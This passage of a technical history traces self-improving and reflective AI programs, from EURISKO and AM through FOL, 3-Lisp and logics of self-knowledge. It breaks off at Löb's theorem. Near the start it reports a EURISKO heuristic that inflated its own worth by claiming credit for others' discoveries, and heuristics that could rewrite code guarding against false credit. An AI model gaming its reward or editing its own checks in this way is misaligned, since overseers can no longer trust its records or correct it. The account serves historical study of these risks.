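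Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for these victories and EURISKO about 40 per cent, and he added that neither could have won without the other. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the program's work, threw out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. His percentages are an impression. Measuring the program's share would require a fleet designed by Lenat alone, one designed by EURISKO alone, and preferably one from a version of EURISKO whose heuristics could not change. None of these took part. The wins are good evidence that the fleets were strong, but much weaker evidence that the program had become better at improving its own methods.

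The game also suited the approach unusually well because a simulated battle produced a clear result for each design, without anyone having to judge it. For heuristics, EURISKO had to rely on its own records of their worth, which could be manipulated. When a discovery proved valuable, the program raised the worth of the heuristics listed as contributors. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced rose quickly almost to the top of the scale. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why, but when they followed it closely, they found that it added its own name to the list of contributors whenever other heuristics made a valuable discovery.

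A EURISKO heuristic could cheat without any intention to do so, because the program generated many variants and kept those with high worth. Any variant that raised its own worth score would survive, whether or not it helped to discover anything. Heuristics could also alter the program's code, including any rule against claiming false credit, so Lenat eventually put a small amount of code out of their reach. Turing had expected the deepest rules of a learning machine to stay fixed. EURISKO gave a practical reason to choose those rules carefully, and the designers of later self-modifying programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, face the same choice.

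### How much of the discovery was in the program

In 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published two assessments of this work in one issue. The first, by Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, dealt with AM. They complained that nobody could tell from Lenat's account how the program had produced its concepts, though they did not dispute that it had. The thesis describes a simple and uniform procedure in which the program takes the most promising task, collects the heuristics relevant to it and applies them. Ritchie and Hanna found that this description did not match the detailed material in the thesis, and that much of the program's work seemed to happen in special-purpose procedures that the description left out.

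AM's discovery of numbers is one of Ritchie and Hanna's most telling examples. AM had two ways of comparing lists, "equal" and "the same length". It searched for a standard form for lists, such that two lists have the same length exactly when their standard forms are equal. Replacing every item with the same mark produces such a form, so (a b) and (c d) both become (T T), which behaves like the number 2. The step is ingenious, but Ritchie and Hanna saw little use for the heuristic behind it elsewhere in AM's work. A programmer who knows that numbers are the goal can, without intending to cheat, write a heuristic that leads to them, and the program then partly rediscovers what the programmer already knew.

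The other assessment came from Lenat himself, with John Seely Brown of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, they located much of the success in the language in which AM wrote its concepts. AM defined each concept by a short function in the programming language Lisp, and it made new concepts by changing these functions slightly. Their account of how AM reached "the same length" makes the point. Equality of lists has a short definition:

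```
same(x, y):
    if x or y is empty or a single symbol:  is x identical to y?
    otherwise:  same(first(x), first(y))  and  same(rest(x), rest(y))
```

The last line compares the first items and then the rest of the lists. If we delete the comparison of first items, the function goes down both lists in step and checks only that they end together. It accepts (a b) and (c d) but rejects (a) and (c d), so it now tests for equal length, which is a different mathematical idea.

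Lisp grew out of mathematics and is built around lists, so a short definition in it has few parts, and most of them mean something mathematically. A small random change to the definition therefore has a fair chance of producing another sensible idea. In other languages the chance may be negligible. In the late 1950s Richard Friedberg tried to make a machine learn to program by rewarding individual instructions in random 64-instruction programs. But an instruction such as "copy position 12 to position 30" has no value apart from the instructions around it. The machine solved some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

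Lenat and Brown used the same reasoning to explain why AM's method had not carried over directly to heuristics. AM's heuristics were long pieces of Lisp code, and small changes to such code usually break it. EURISKO's records, with their many small parts, were meant to restore the earlier advantage, so that changing one part would again produce a different but sensible heuristic. This worked to some extent, but the right parts depend on what the heuristics are about, and EURISKO's records needed new kinds of parts as it moved into new subjects. The program could add some, but progress still depended heavily on Lenat to see that the old representation no longer fitted and to design a better one.

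This makes the stall seem less peculiar to one program. GPS needed a good set of differences, and EURISKO needed a good way of writing heuristics. In both cases a person had supplied what made the search manageable, and finding a replacement was harder than the problems the program could solve. Lenat came to think that EURISKO also lacked the broad everyday knowledge from which people draw analogies. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand, and he worked on it for most of the rest of his life.

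For decades, outsiders could not check any of this against the programs. After Lenat's death in 2023, programmers drew attention to source files for AM and EURISKO in public archives, including the backup tapes of Stanford's AI laboratory, and they got AM running again on a revived version of its old Lisp system. The files establish that substantial programs existed and make it possible in principle to answer Ritchie and Hanna's questions. Someone could, for example, remove the heuristic for standard forms and see what AM still finds. No published study appears to have done this systematically. Researchers also cannot tell from the code alone how much Lenat steered EURISKO in the runs before the tournaments, since his decisions about what to keep were not part of the program.

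### Can a program improve itself without limit?

By the turn of the century, repeated stalls of this kind had led to a general doctrine, called the "bootstrap fallacy", that no machine can go on improving itself indefinitely. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall accepted that this was true of every learning program built by then, though he thought AM and EURISKO had come closest to being exceptions. He asked whether it must be true of every possible learning program.

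Hall asked whether there is a threshold for learning above which a program can improve itself without limit. He drew an analogy with computers, which become *universal* above a fairly low threshold of complexity, meaning that with enough time and memory they can compute whatever any other computer can. A machine as intelligent as the people who built it might not be above the learning threshold. It could build another machine like itself, and the series could continue forever without any improvement. A human-level program running a thousand times faster than a person would produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a few weeks, but it might still be unable to form any idea that a person could not.

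One argument against such a threshold is that nobody has seen anything above it. Many animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee. People learn fastest when young and then settle down, with no runaway growth in intelligence. The history of AI also supports this argument. Hall distinguishes systems that learned from experience, but only within an area fixed in advance, from general systems that gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. GPS, with its supplied tables, was the second kind. Hall adds that automatic programming, the most direct route to a program that extends itself, had nearly disappeared as a field since the early 1980s. He says its main surviving branch, which breeds programs by variation and selection, reached the same limit as AM.

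A more theoretical argument concerns *inductive bias*, the tendency to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. A learner needs a bias because endlessly many generalisations fit any set of observations. A strong bias makes learning fast but only in the cases it suits, while a weak one leaves too much to search. If this trade-off is unavoidable, every usable learner is limited. In AM, for example, the fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics was a strong bias that helped until the subject changed.

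The most mathematical argument on the other side rests on Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which will eventually find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No program can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and he infers that no theorem could limit a learner to a fixed level. This argument ignores the amount of computation required. EURISKO stopped because finding the next good heuristic had come to take too much computation, not because it was impossible. Better approximations to Solomonoff's method may have the same problem, with the computation they need growing much faster than their usefulness.

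Two further arguments come from biology. Every factory we know of needs outside help to make another factory, yet cells reproduce, so the failure of all attempts so far does not prove that something is impossible. Hall suggests that a mind might contain a universal constructor of concepts, as von Neumann's automaton contains a universal constructor of machines. But von Neumann's constructor does not decide which machines are worth building, and EURISKO had difficulty with that kind of decision. The second argument, from evolution, is more relevant. Evolution also searches by variation, and each new structure enlarges the space to be searched, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, much as AM stalled. Since it did not, Hall infers that something keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might use the same mechanism once they understand it. Another possible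 explanation is that evolution had billions of years and vast populations to work with.

Hall finds science the most persuasive example. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a mistaken approach for a whole career. The scientific community lasts longer, and its members try different approaches, so over time it can search among biases and find one that suits the problem. He sees no upper limit to what it can learn. If we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them, so he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

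This is a good answer to the argument from inductive bias, because it shows how a system of limited learners can overcome the limits of each one. It is weaker as evidence that no limit exists, because a few centuries of growth would look the same if the limit were merely distant. Some of that growth also came from large increases in the number of scientists and their funding rather than from better methods. The argument also applies only to machines that can already do a scientist's work, which excludes programs like AM and EURISKO.

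Hall reached the reassuring conclusion that unlimited improvement would not begin suddenly with one program in one laboratory if it needed a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. He expected the first human-level systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Contrary to his forecast, writing programs has become one of the things that AI systems do best.

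## Programs that could examine and redirect their own reasoning

TEIRESIAS could not alter the interpreter that ran MYCIN's rules. Another line of research tried to give programs access to their own interpreters. It goes back to November 1958, when John McCarthy presented a paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, about a program that nobody had yet written.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed an "advice taker" that people could improve by telling it things. The theorem provers of the day treated formulas as data, but their heuristics were part of the code, so only a programmer could change them. McCarthy wanted to state the heuristics in the same formal language as the facts.

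In his example, the program plans a trip to the airport. Its premises include that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. From these and the goal of being at the airport, the program deduces that walking to the car and then driving would work. Its last conclusion is a command to walk to the car, which it carries out. If somebody added the sentence that a train runs to the airport, the program could use it in any later plan without anyone changing the code.

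McCarthy granted that commands, the usual way to instruct a computer, run faster than statements. But the order of statements matters less, and the person making them needs to know less about the program's current state. He also thought that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it.

This design requires sentences about the program itself. A heuristic such as "to get somewhere, first look up what you know about journeys" is a statement about how the program should search its own memory. The program also needs facts about its current state. McCarthy planned a routine that would examine the *main list*, which at the start contains only the goal, and record observations about it. One such observation might be that the list's only sentence expresses a want. A small set of standing orders would then use the observations to fetch relevant premises. He had not yet worked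 out the standing orders or a notation for the observations.

In the discussion after the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected, among other things, that McCarthy let the program chain together statements that use the word "at". If the desk is at home and home is at a place in the county, the program concludes that the desk is at that place. But if "at" means "right next to", the program will soon conclude that everything is next to everything else. A false sentence about the program's own search could do more damage, because it could misdirect every later plan.

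The proposal did leave a practical legacy in the programming language Lisp. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky said they would program the Advice Taker in this new language, which was designed for manipulating symbolic expressions. Lisp represents programs as lists, the same kind of structure that Lisp programs work on.

A program can, however, store a description of its own reasoning without changing how it reasons. Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), gave the example of a program that repairs electronic circuits. A user might want it to assume that the power supply works unless told otherwise. An ordinary theorem prover could store a description of this policy and deduce what a reasoner that followed it would conclude, but its own inferences would not change. The description must have a *causal connection* to the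 program's reasoning, so that changing one changes the other. Two systems, FOL and 3-Lisp, provided this connection in different ways.

### FOL and its theory of proofs

Richard Weyhrauch developed FOL, named after first-order logic, at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s. He presented it in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978) as a working demonstration that logic could be practical in AI, when he considered formal systems "out of favor" in the field. A journal version followed in 1980.

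A user of FOL sets up a theory by giving its language and axioms, then directs the program to make deductions. The user can also attach ordinary computer programs to the theory's symbols. If "+" has the machine's addition routine attached, FOL finds that 2 + 3 = 5 by running the routine instead of proving it from axioms.

A theory called META describes the formulas and proofs of another theory, the object theory. A statement in META of the form Theorem(*f*) means that the formula *f* has a proof in the object theory. META's symbols are attached to the data structures in which FOL stores formulas, so FOL can answer a question in META about a formula by examining the formula itself. A *reflection rule* allows FOL to assert *f* in the object theory once it has established Theorem(*f*) in META, and to assert Theorem(*f*) in META once it has proved *f* in the object theory.

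A small example shows how this saves work. Let A ↔ B mean that A and B are both true or both false, and take the formula

p ↔ (q ↔ (r ↔ (q ↔ (p ↔ r)))).

The formula is true whatever p, q and r are. We can prove this in the theory below by swapping and regrouping the letters until the two p's are together, and likewise the q's and r's. Each pair, such as p ↔ p, is always true, so we can drop it. With thirty letters that each occur twice, this method may take hundreds of steps, and trying every combination of true and false would mean checking more than a billion cases.

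In META, we can prove that every formula built only from letters and ↔ has a proof if each letter occurs an even number of times, because swapping and regrouping will always bring equal letters together. We then attach a program that counts letters. Given the formula with thirty letters, FOL counts sixty occurrences, derives Theorem(*f*) in META, and uses the reflection rule to assert the formula in the theory below META without constructing the long proof.

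If META describes the lower theory correctly, the rule adds no new theorems and only saves FOL from writing out proofs that already exist in principle. But if the counting program wrongly treated three occurrences as even, FOL would accept p ↔ (p ↔ p), which is true exactly when p is true, and so could "prove" any statement p. Nothing in the lower theory would reveal the error, because FOL skipped the proof that would have failed there. Anyone using the reflection rule therefore has to trust META and the programs attached to it, instead of relying on each individual proof.

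The user also has to think of the useful fact about proofs. FOL can apply the even-number theorem quickly, but it has no procedure for noticing that counting letters might help. META is also separate from the theory it describes. When a theory reasons about its own provability, paradoxes arise that the logics of self-belief have to avoid.

### Smith's reflection hypothesis

Smith saw FOL as a leading example of a common design in which a program represents facts in one language and reasons in another. FOL used logic for the facts and Lisp for the reasoning. Smith wanted a single language for both, so that a program could describe and control its reasoning in the same terms it used for everything else.

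Smith began from a *reflection hypothesis*, which he found implicit in much of the AI research of the time. Under this hypothesis, a program that can reason about the world because a process inside it manipulates representations of the world could also reason about itself, if that process manipulated representations of the program's own operations and structures. Smith saw no reason to believe that all knowledge works by representation, and he doubted even that anyone could build a machine whose knowledge does. He adopted the hypothesis despite these doubts because so many researchers relied on it without making it precise.

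He illustrated the causal connection he wanted with a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream. The analysis is useless if the canoeist cannot remember what he was doing before he fell in, or if he then paddles exactly as before. Similarly, a reflective program must be able to describe its own running state, and changing the description must change the state.

Smith worked this out for Lisp in a new dialect called 3-Lisp, which he described in the thesis and in papers of 1984. Following it requires three terms for what a Lisp interpreter works with:

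- An *expression* is a piece of a program, such as a number, a name or a bracketed list. In `(+ 5 (/ 12 N))`, the first item of each list names a procedure and the rest are its inputs, so the expression means 5 + 12/N.
- The *environment* records what each name stands for, for example that N is 4.
- The *continuation* is what remains to be done with a result. While the interpreter is working out `(/ 12 N)`, the continuation is "add the result to 5 and print the sum".

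Because Lisp expressions are lists, a programmer can write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp. Such an interpreter is called *meta-circular*, and McCarthy had included one in his original report on the language. Its main procedure, which Smith calls `normalise`, works roughly like this:

```
normalise(exp, env, cont):
    exp is a number:   pass exp to cont
    exp is a name:     look exp up in env and pass the value to cont
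    exp is a call:     normalise the inputs, run the procedure,
                       and pass the result to cont
```

In ordinary Lisp, this is only a model. If we change `env` as it runs, the simulated program behaves differently, but the environment of the program actually running stays the same.

### A place to stand

Smith tried out the obvious remedy on paper, an instruction that returns the program's actual environment and continuation, and found that it does not work. The continuation it returns starts at the point where the program receives its environment and continuation. In one of his examples, the program prints its environment and then calls the continuation to deliver a final answer. The call takes the program back to that starting point, so it prints again, with part of the answer where the environment should be, and stops with an error.

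The instruction provides a view of the interpreter, Smith wrote, but no adequate "place to stand" while looking.

Smith's solution was to run the inspecting code alongside the interpreter. He introduced *reflective procedures* and added a case to `normalise`:

```
    exp calls a reflective procedure:
        run that procedure on the inputs (as written), env and cont
```

A reflective procedure receives its argument as an unevaluated expression, along with the environment and continuation of the program that called it. It has its own environment and continuation, so it can examine the caller's without disturbing them.

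For example, a programmer might want to stop divisions by zero. In slightly simplified 3-Lisp, the following reflective procedure does this:

```
(define SAFE
  (lambda reflect [[exp] env cont]
    (if (zero-divisor exp env)
        (cont '0)
        (normalise exp env cont))))
```

Here `lambda` introduces a procedure, `reflect` makes it reflective, and the square brackets enclose the names of what it receives. `zero-divisor` is an ordinary helper procedure that looks up the divisor and tests whether it is zero. The mark in `'0` shows that the numeral 0 is a piece of program, because reflective procedures work on pieces of program.

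Suppose that N is 0 and the program reaches `(+ 5 (SAFE (/ 12 N)))`:

1. The interpreter works out the first input of `+`, which is 5, and turns to the second. The continuation is now "add the result to 5 and print the sum".
2. It finds that `SAFE` is reflective. Instead of carrying out the division, it gives `SAFE` the expression `(/ 12 N)`, the environment in which N is 0, and the continuation.
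3. `SAFE` looks up N and finds that the next step would be a division by zero.
4. It passes 0 to the continuation. The addition resumes and the program prints 5.

If N is 4, `SAFE` passes the expression back to `normalise` with the same environment and continuation. The division yields 3 and the program prints 8.

A reflective procedure can also change the environment or discard the continuation. One of Smith's examples, `DEBUG`, evaluates its input in an environment where every number is doubled. If X is 3 and Y is 4, `(+ X (DEBUG Y))` gives 3 + 8, or 11. Another, `QUIT`, never calls the continuation, so in `(+ 2 (QUIT))` the addition never happens.

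3-Lisp can carry out any of these changes but cannot judge whether they are improvements. If 12/N is the cost per person of a trip that nobody joined, 0 may be a sensible answer, but it is badly wrong if 12/N is a speed and a faulty clock recorded the time N as zero. Without `SAFE`, an error message would have alerted someone to the second case.

### An endless tower on a finite machine

A reflective procedure runs at the same level as the interpreter and has its own environment and continuation. Another interpreter must keep track of these, and it too must be open to reflection. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters. The user's program is at level 1, a 3-Lisp interpreter at level 2 runs it, another copy at level 3 runs that interpreter, and so on. A reflective procedure called from level 1 runs at level 2, and any reflective procedure it calls runs at level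 3.

The tower can be built because almost all of it does nothing that needs recording. Until a program reflects, level 2 runs the standard interpreter on the user's program, level 3 runs the standard interpreter on level 2, and so on up the tower. Since the behaviour of these levels is completely predictable, the machine does not have to run them. If a program inspects a level, the machine only has to produce the state that level would have been in.

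The implementation therefore has one active processor that moves between levels. It runs the level 1 program directly until it meets a reflective procedure. It then passes the current environment and continuation to the procedure as data and moves up to level 2, where it runs the procedure's body directly. When the body calls the standard interpreter, as `SAFE` does by calling `normalise`, the processor saves whatever it will need at level 2 and moves down again. At any moment a program has reflected only finitely many times, so the implementation has to store the state of only finitely many levels.

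In 3-Lisp, the regress stops because the machine creates each further level only when a program invokes it. A program that kept invoking higher levels forever would never finish. Von Neumann's automaton and programs that print themselves avoid the regress differently, by using one finite description as both instructions and material to copy.

Smith described two limits on what a program can learn about itself in this way. It can inspect its state only as it was just before it reflected, because reflecting changes that state. The state is also represented according to a particular theory of how Lisp works. Lisp's theorists use the concepts of environments and continuations to explain the language, and a different theory would have given the program different objects to inspect.

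He also chose not to pass the whole of the computer's memory to a reflective procedure. All levels share that memory, so if a program saves a continuation, overwrites a list, and then returns to the continuation, the list stays overwritten.

The largest limit, which concerns McCarthy's original aim, is that a 3-Lisp program can redirect any step of its own running but cannot state a fact about it. It can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot assert that x is 3, so Smith did not consider the language fully reflective. FOL can state and use facts about proofs, but it relies on procedures written in another language, Lisp. Smith turned to Lisp in 1981 to work out part of the problem in a simpler setting, after spending most of the previous five years on Mantiq, a more ambitious language meant to combine description and control.

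### From self-knowledge to a programmer's tool

Programming language researchers quickly adopted Smith's mechanism but dropped much of his philosophy. In *Reification: Reflection without Metaphysics* (1984), Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand presented a language called Brown and separated two operations that Smith had combined. *Reification* turns the interpreter's expression, environment and continuation into data that a program can use, as when `SAFE` receives its three inputs. *Reflection*, in their narrower sense of the word, does the reverse, loading the interpreter with data from the program, as when `SAFE` calls `normalise`. Neither operation requires a tower. *3-lisp*, an online explanation of Smith's language, notes that programmers now usually use "reification" for what he called reflection.

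Four years later, Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988) gave a mathematical account of the tower that does not use reflection to explain reflection. This let researchers study the tower with the ordinary tools of programming-language theory.

The mechanism reached widely used software in a more restricted form, the *metaobject protocol*. In object-oriented programming, a class describes a kind of object, such as a bank account with a balance. In the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS), classes are also objects that a program can examine. When a program reads an account's balance, the system calls a documented procedure that depends on what kind of class "account" is. A programmer can define a new kind of class in which this procedure also records who read the balance, or fetches the balance from a disk, without changing the rest of the program.

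hopl.info's *3-LISP*, an entry in a catalogue of programming languages, lists Brown as a development of 3-Lisp and CLOS among the languages it influenced. A catalogue entry is thin evidence by itself, but the people involved support it. The standard book on the subject, *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol* (1991), is by Gregor Kiczales, Jim des Rivières and Daniel Bobrow. Des Rivières had worked with Smith on implementing 3-Lisp. Bobrow had helped bring Smith to the Xerox research centre in the summer of 1976, when Smith tried to describe Bobrow and Terry Winograd's language KRL in KRL itself and first thought of a reflective language.

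Not all later reflection derives from 3-Lisp, however. Smith pointed to debuggers that could inspect a running program, and to the fact that Lisp had long let programs call the interpreter. He described his contribution as making explicit what programmers already knew.

A metaobject protocol gives access at selected points, such as reading a field or creating an object, and leaves most of the interpreter closed. This makes fast implementations easier, because the protocol fixes in advance which operations a programmer can change. The program has the access Smith wanted for it, but a person supplies the reasons for using it. A programmer decides, for example, that balances should come from a disk, then writes and tests the procedure.

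### Agents that reason about what to think next

Jon Doyle, who also worked at MIT, focused more on how a program might supply such reasons itself. In his truth maintenance system of the late 1970s, each belief has a record of the reasons for it. If a program believes that a circuit is dead because the power supply has failed, and then finds that the supply works, it can use the record to withdraw its conclusion about the circuit. As Smith noted, these records both describe the program's beliefs and help determine what it believes next.

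Doyle's 1980 thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, extended the idea to decisions. He treated reasoning as a kind of action, so a program would choose its next inference the same way it chose what to do in the world, by setting out arguments for and against the options. It would describe its beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in one language, so that any of them could serve as a premise. A circuit-repair program of this kind might list two reasons to stop simulating a faulty amplifier: the last three simulations were inconclusive, and a direct measurement would take a minute.

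Unlike 3-Lisp, this provides a place for reasons about reasoning, but it doesn't settle which reasons are good. The repair program has to estimate how useful another simulation would be. Deliberating about how to make that estimate uses up the time the estimate was meant to save, so at some point the program has to follow a policy without examining it.

John Batali's 1983 MIT memo, *Computational Introspection*, compared the systems of Doyle, Smith and Weyhrauch. Batali argued that an intelligent agent needs introspection because some of the problems it must solve are about its own thinking, and it cannot formulate them unless it can represent that thinking. For instance, an agent that gets stuck in a loop while analyzing a circuit has to solve a problem in its own reasoning. Batali proposed that an agent should act according to a theory of intelligent action and also have access to a statement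 of that theory. Its builders would then have to explain why its ways of acting tend to achieve its goals, and the agent could use the explanation to judge its own conduct. He described what such a theory should accomplish, but nobody had yet developed one.

### What McCarthy still found missing

In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, a draft he never treated as finished, McCarthy (2004) returned to what a program should know about itself, more than forty years after the Advice Taker. He thought computers could be far more self-aware than people, because a program can read every part of its own memory. But he expected useful self-awareness to be hard to achieve even in the most advanced logical languages available, which had to express facts about intentions, hopes and policies that persist while the details of the machine's state keep changing.

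Some of the facts he wanted machines to record are about the limits of their own awareness. A robot should be able to record that it will notice if its battery runs low. If a sensor breaks, it should be able to record instead that the battery might run low without its noticing. The robot would then have a reason to recharge early, which it could not get from the battery reading alone.

McCarthy also thought programming languages were inadequate. He imagined a program that drives a car while a higher-level program observes it and changes what it does. The only hardware this needed was a clock that could interrupt the driving program at intervals, and every computer had one. The software would need facilities "whose nature may be presently unknown". He thought that Lisp's treatment of programs as data would probably be necessary. He regretted that programmers hardly used it except for macros,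 which rewrite program text before it runs, and that newer languages had abandoned it.

In one of his examples, a program changes its plan in a way that provably does no harm. The task is to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that no neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so one colour will always be left for it, and the program can safely colour it last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours, so the program can postpone it too. It can postpone every state in this way and then colour them all without undoing a choice. The program has improved the order of its tasks by examining its own task list.

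McCarthy hoped most of all that SNARK, a theorem prover by Mark Stickel, would one day observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. SNARK is written in Lisp, so it can access its own lemmas, but it would also need a way to recognise that two lemmas are equivalent and some reason to treat repetition as a likely cause of its slowness. McCarthy suggested a supervising program that checks a prover's intermediate results and, if too many are redundant, restarts it with a ban on sentences of a certain form. Someone would still have to set the threshold for redundancy, and the ban might exclude sentences that the proof needs.

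## Logics of a reasoner that knows its own beliefs

FOL kept META, its theory of proofs, separate from the theory whose proofs META described. A reasoner that knows its own beliefs has no such separation, because its statements about its beliefs are themselves beliefs. In 1960 the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that such a reasoner can reach a contradiction from assumptions that look harmless. AI researchers knew the result. McCarthy's note *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981) lists the assumptions as "three desirable axioms" and says they are inconsistent together. By March 1986 the theory of reasoning about knowledge had its own conference, in Monterey, California, and at least three of the papers there were about reasoners that can refer to themselves.

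### The knower paradox

Some facts about a reasoner stop being true once the reasoner believes them. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gave the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would remain true. Perlis's agent only gains a false belief, whereas in Kaplan and Montague's case general principles about knowledge lead to a contradiction.

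Their argument needs a sentence that refers to itself, and the gap-filling trick that lets a program print its own text can produce one. Take this template:

"A knows the negation of the sentence you get by taking ___ and filling its gap with its own quotation."

If we fill the gap with a quotation of the whole template, we get a sentence D. The sentence that D describes is D itself, so D states that A knows D to be false. In symbols, with K for "A knows" and quotation marks to name a sentence,

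D ↔ K('¬D').

Kaplan and Montague did this inside a formal system that uses numbers as names for sentences. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi explain in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (2023) that a very small theory of arithmetic is enough.

The paradox rests on three assumptions:

- *Truth*: if A knows ¬D, then ¬D.
- *Known truth*: A knows the *Truth* assumption.
- *Closure*: if ¬D follows from *Truth*, and A knows *Truth*, then A knows ¬D.

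De Vos and colleagues set out the derivation in fourteen steps, which we can shorten to four:

1. Suppose that D is true. Then A knows ¬D, because that is what D states, and by *Truth* D is false. So D cannot be true, which proves ¬D.
2. Step 1 used only *Truth* and the definition of D, so ¬D follows from *Truth*.
3. By *Known truth* and *Closure*, A knows ¬D.
4. But D states exactly this, so D is true after all, which contradicts step 1.

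None of the assumptions requires A to know much. Each concerns a single sentence and is an instance of a principle that most logics of knowledge accept for all sentences. Kaplan and Montague reached the argument from the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test that the pupils will not foresee. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, calls their version a "purified form" of the puzzle.

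In 1963 Montague proved a more general result. A theory is inconsistent if it contains a little arithmetic and the principle "if p is known, then p" for every sentence p, and if every theorem of the theory is known. To prove this, let N be a sentence equivalent to "N is not known". If N were known, it would be true and therefore not known, so N is not known. This is equivalent to N, so N is a theorem. But every theorem is known, so N is known, which is a contradiction.

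Replacing knowledge with belief, which can be false, does not remove the problem. In 1980 Richmond Thomason considered an agent that believes some arithmetic and all logical truths, and draws the consequences of its beliefs. Whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. For each sentence, it believes that if it believes the sentence, then the sentence is true. He proved that such an agent believes every sentence, including 0 = 1.

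### Predicate or operator

In these arguments "knows" is a *predicate* of sentences, which means that it attaches to the name of a sentence, as "is short" does in "'Snow is white' is short". Montague recommended treating such notions as *modal operators* instead. An operator attaches to the sentence itself, as "not" does, to form a longer one. If p is "the door is open", then Kp is "A knows that the door is open", which contains p without quoting or naming it.

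The standard modal logic of knowledge, S5, contains the principle that whatever is known is true and the rule that every theorem is known. Montague proved this combination inconsistent, but S5 is consistent as an operator logic because its language has no names for sentences and so cannot express D or N.

For the same reason, the language cannot express much that a self-examining program would need. "Some of my beliefs are false" means that there is an x such that I believe x and x is not true. Here x is a variable that stands for a sentence, and an ordinary operator cannot take such a variable. Bolander notes in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* that AI researchers found predicates attractive because they allow stronger introspective beliefs.

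Perlis argued that treating knowledge as an operator avoids paradox only because the operator's language is weaker. He took S5 and added the means to name sentences, to substitute one expression for another, and to call the result true, using rules for truth that are consistent by themselves. The combination is inconsistent because it can express "I do not know that this sentence is true", and Montague's argument then applies almost unchanged. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim also concluded that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. The choice between an operator and a predicate therefore matters less than whether the reasoner can talk about its own sentences. If it can, its designer has to weaken some principle about knowledge or belief.

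### Two repairs and what they cost

In *The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* (1986), Jim des Rivières, of the 3-Lisp project, and Hector Levesque proposed a repair. They kept "knows" as a predicate but applied the axioms about knowledge only to sentences that translate some sentence of the modal language. The predicate version is then as consistent as the modal logic it copies. D and N are still in the predicate language, but they translate no modal sentence, so the axioms do not apply to them.

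The axioms also fail to cover many harmless sentences. For example, suppose that A knows that some of A's beliefs are false. It should follow that some of A's beliefs are false. But the restricted principle of truth does not allow this inference, because that sentence contains a variable for beliefs and has no modal counterpart. The reasoner can state general facts about its beliefs, but it cannot apply the logic of knowledge to them.

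De Vos and colleagues judge solutions to the paradox by a test from the philosopher Susan Haack, under which a solution that rejects a principle must give a reason besides the fact that the principle leads to paradox. The restriction does poorly on this test because it marks off a safe set of sentences but gives no independent reason why knowledge should stop implying truth outside that set.

Perlis cared more about keeping the whole language. In *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985), Perlis described a reasoner that believes B, later learns that B is false, and remembers having believed it. It should conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false and may still be false. A program that deletes B has no record of the mistake to reason from. Sorting sentences into levels, each of which can mention only lower ones, does not help, because we could not say that John has a false belief without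 first knowing that belief's level.

He therefore weakened the rule for truth. Normally "'p' is true" is equivalent to p, which produces a contradiction when p is the liar sentence L, "L is not true". Perlis adapted methods from Paul Gilmore and Saul Kripke, in which the rule treats "'q' is not true" as "'not-q' is true". Sentences that do not mention truth behave as before. For L, the rule implies only that L is true exactly when its negation is true, so no contradiction follows. But if neither counts as true, as in Kripke's approach, then L is not true, which is what L states, so the reasoner can assert L but cannot assert that L is true.

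Perlis offered two theories of belief. In one, called STAT, "I believe p" means that p is provable in the reasoner's own theory, and "I know p" means that the reasoner believes p and p is true. Whatever the reasoner proves, it can also prove that it believes. But it cannot prove in general that its beliefs are true, and for some self-referential sentences it does not know that the sentence is either true or false. STAT is also tied to a fixed list of axioms. If the reasoner learns something new, its definition of belief still refers to what it could prove before.

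The other theory, DYNA, allows beliefs such as "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one", which STAT can prove only in trivial cases. DYNA allows them only when the sentence believed, here "I have an elder brother", does not itself mention belief, so the reasoner has few or no beliefs about its beliefs about its beliefs. Perlis left open how far a single theory could combine the advantages of both.

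### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

STAT cannot prove the sentence about the elder brother because of a general theorem about formal systems. That theorem extends Kurt Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*, published in 1931. By Gödel's theorem, if a formal system is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine can check, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

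Leon Henkin later asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that it is, by proving a much stronger theorem. *Löb's theorem* states that if the system proves □p → p, where □p means "p is provable in the system", then it proves p. A Henkin sentence h is equivalent to □h, so the system proves □h → h and therefore proves h.

The derivation relies on three facts about provability, now called Löb's derivability conditions:

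- (a) If the system proves p, it proves □p.
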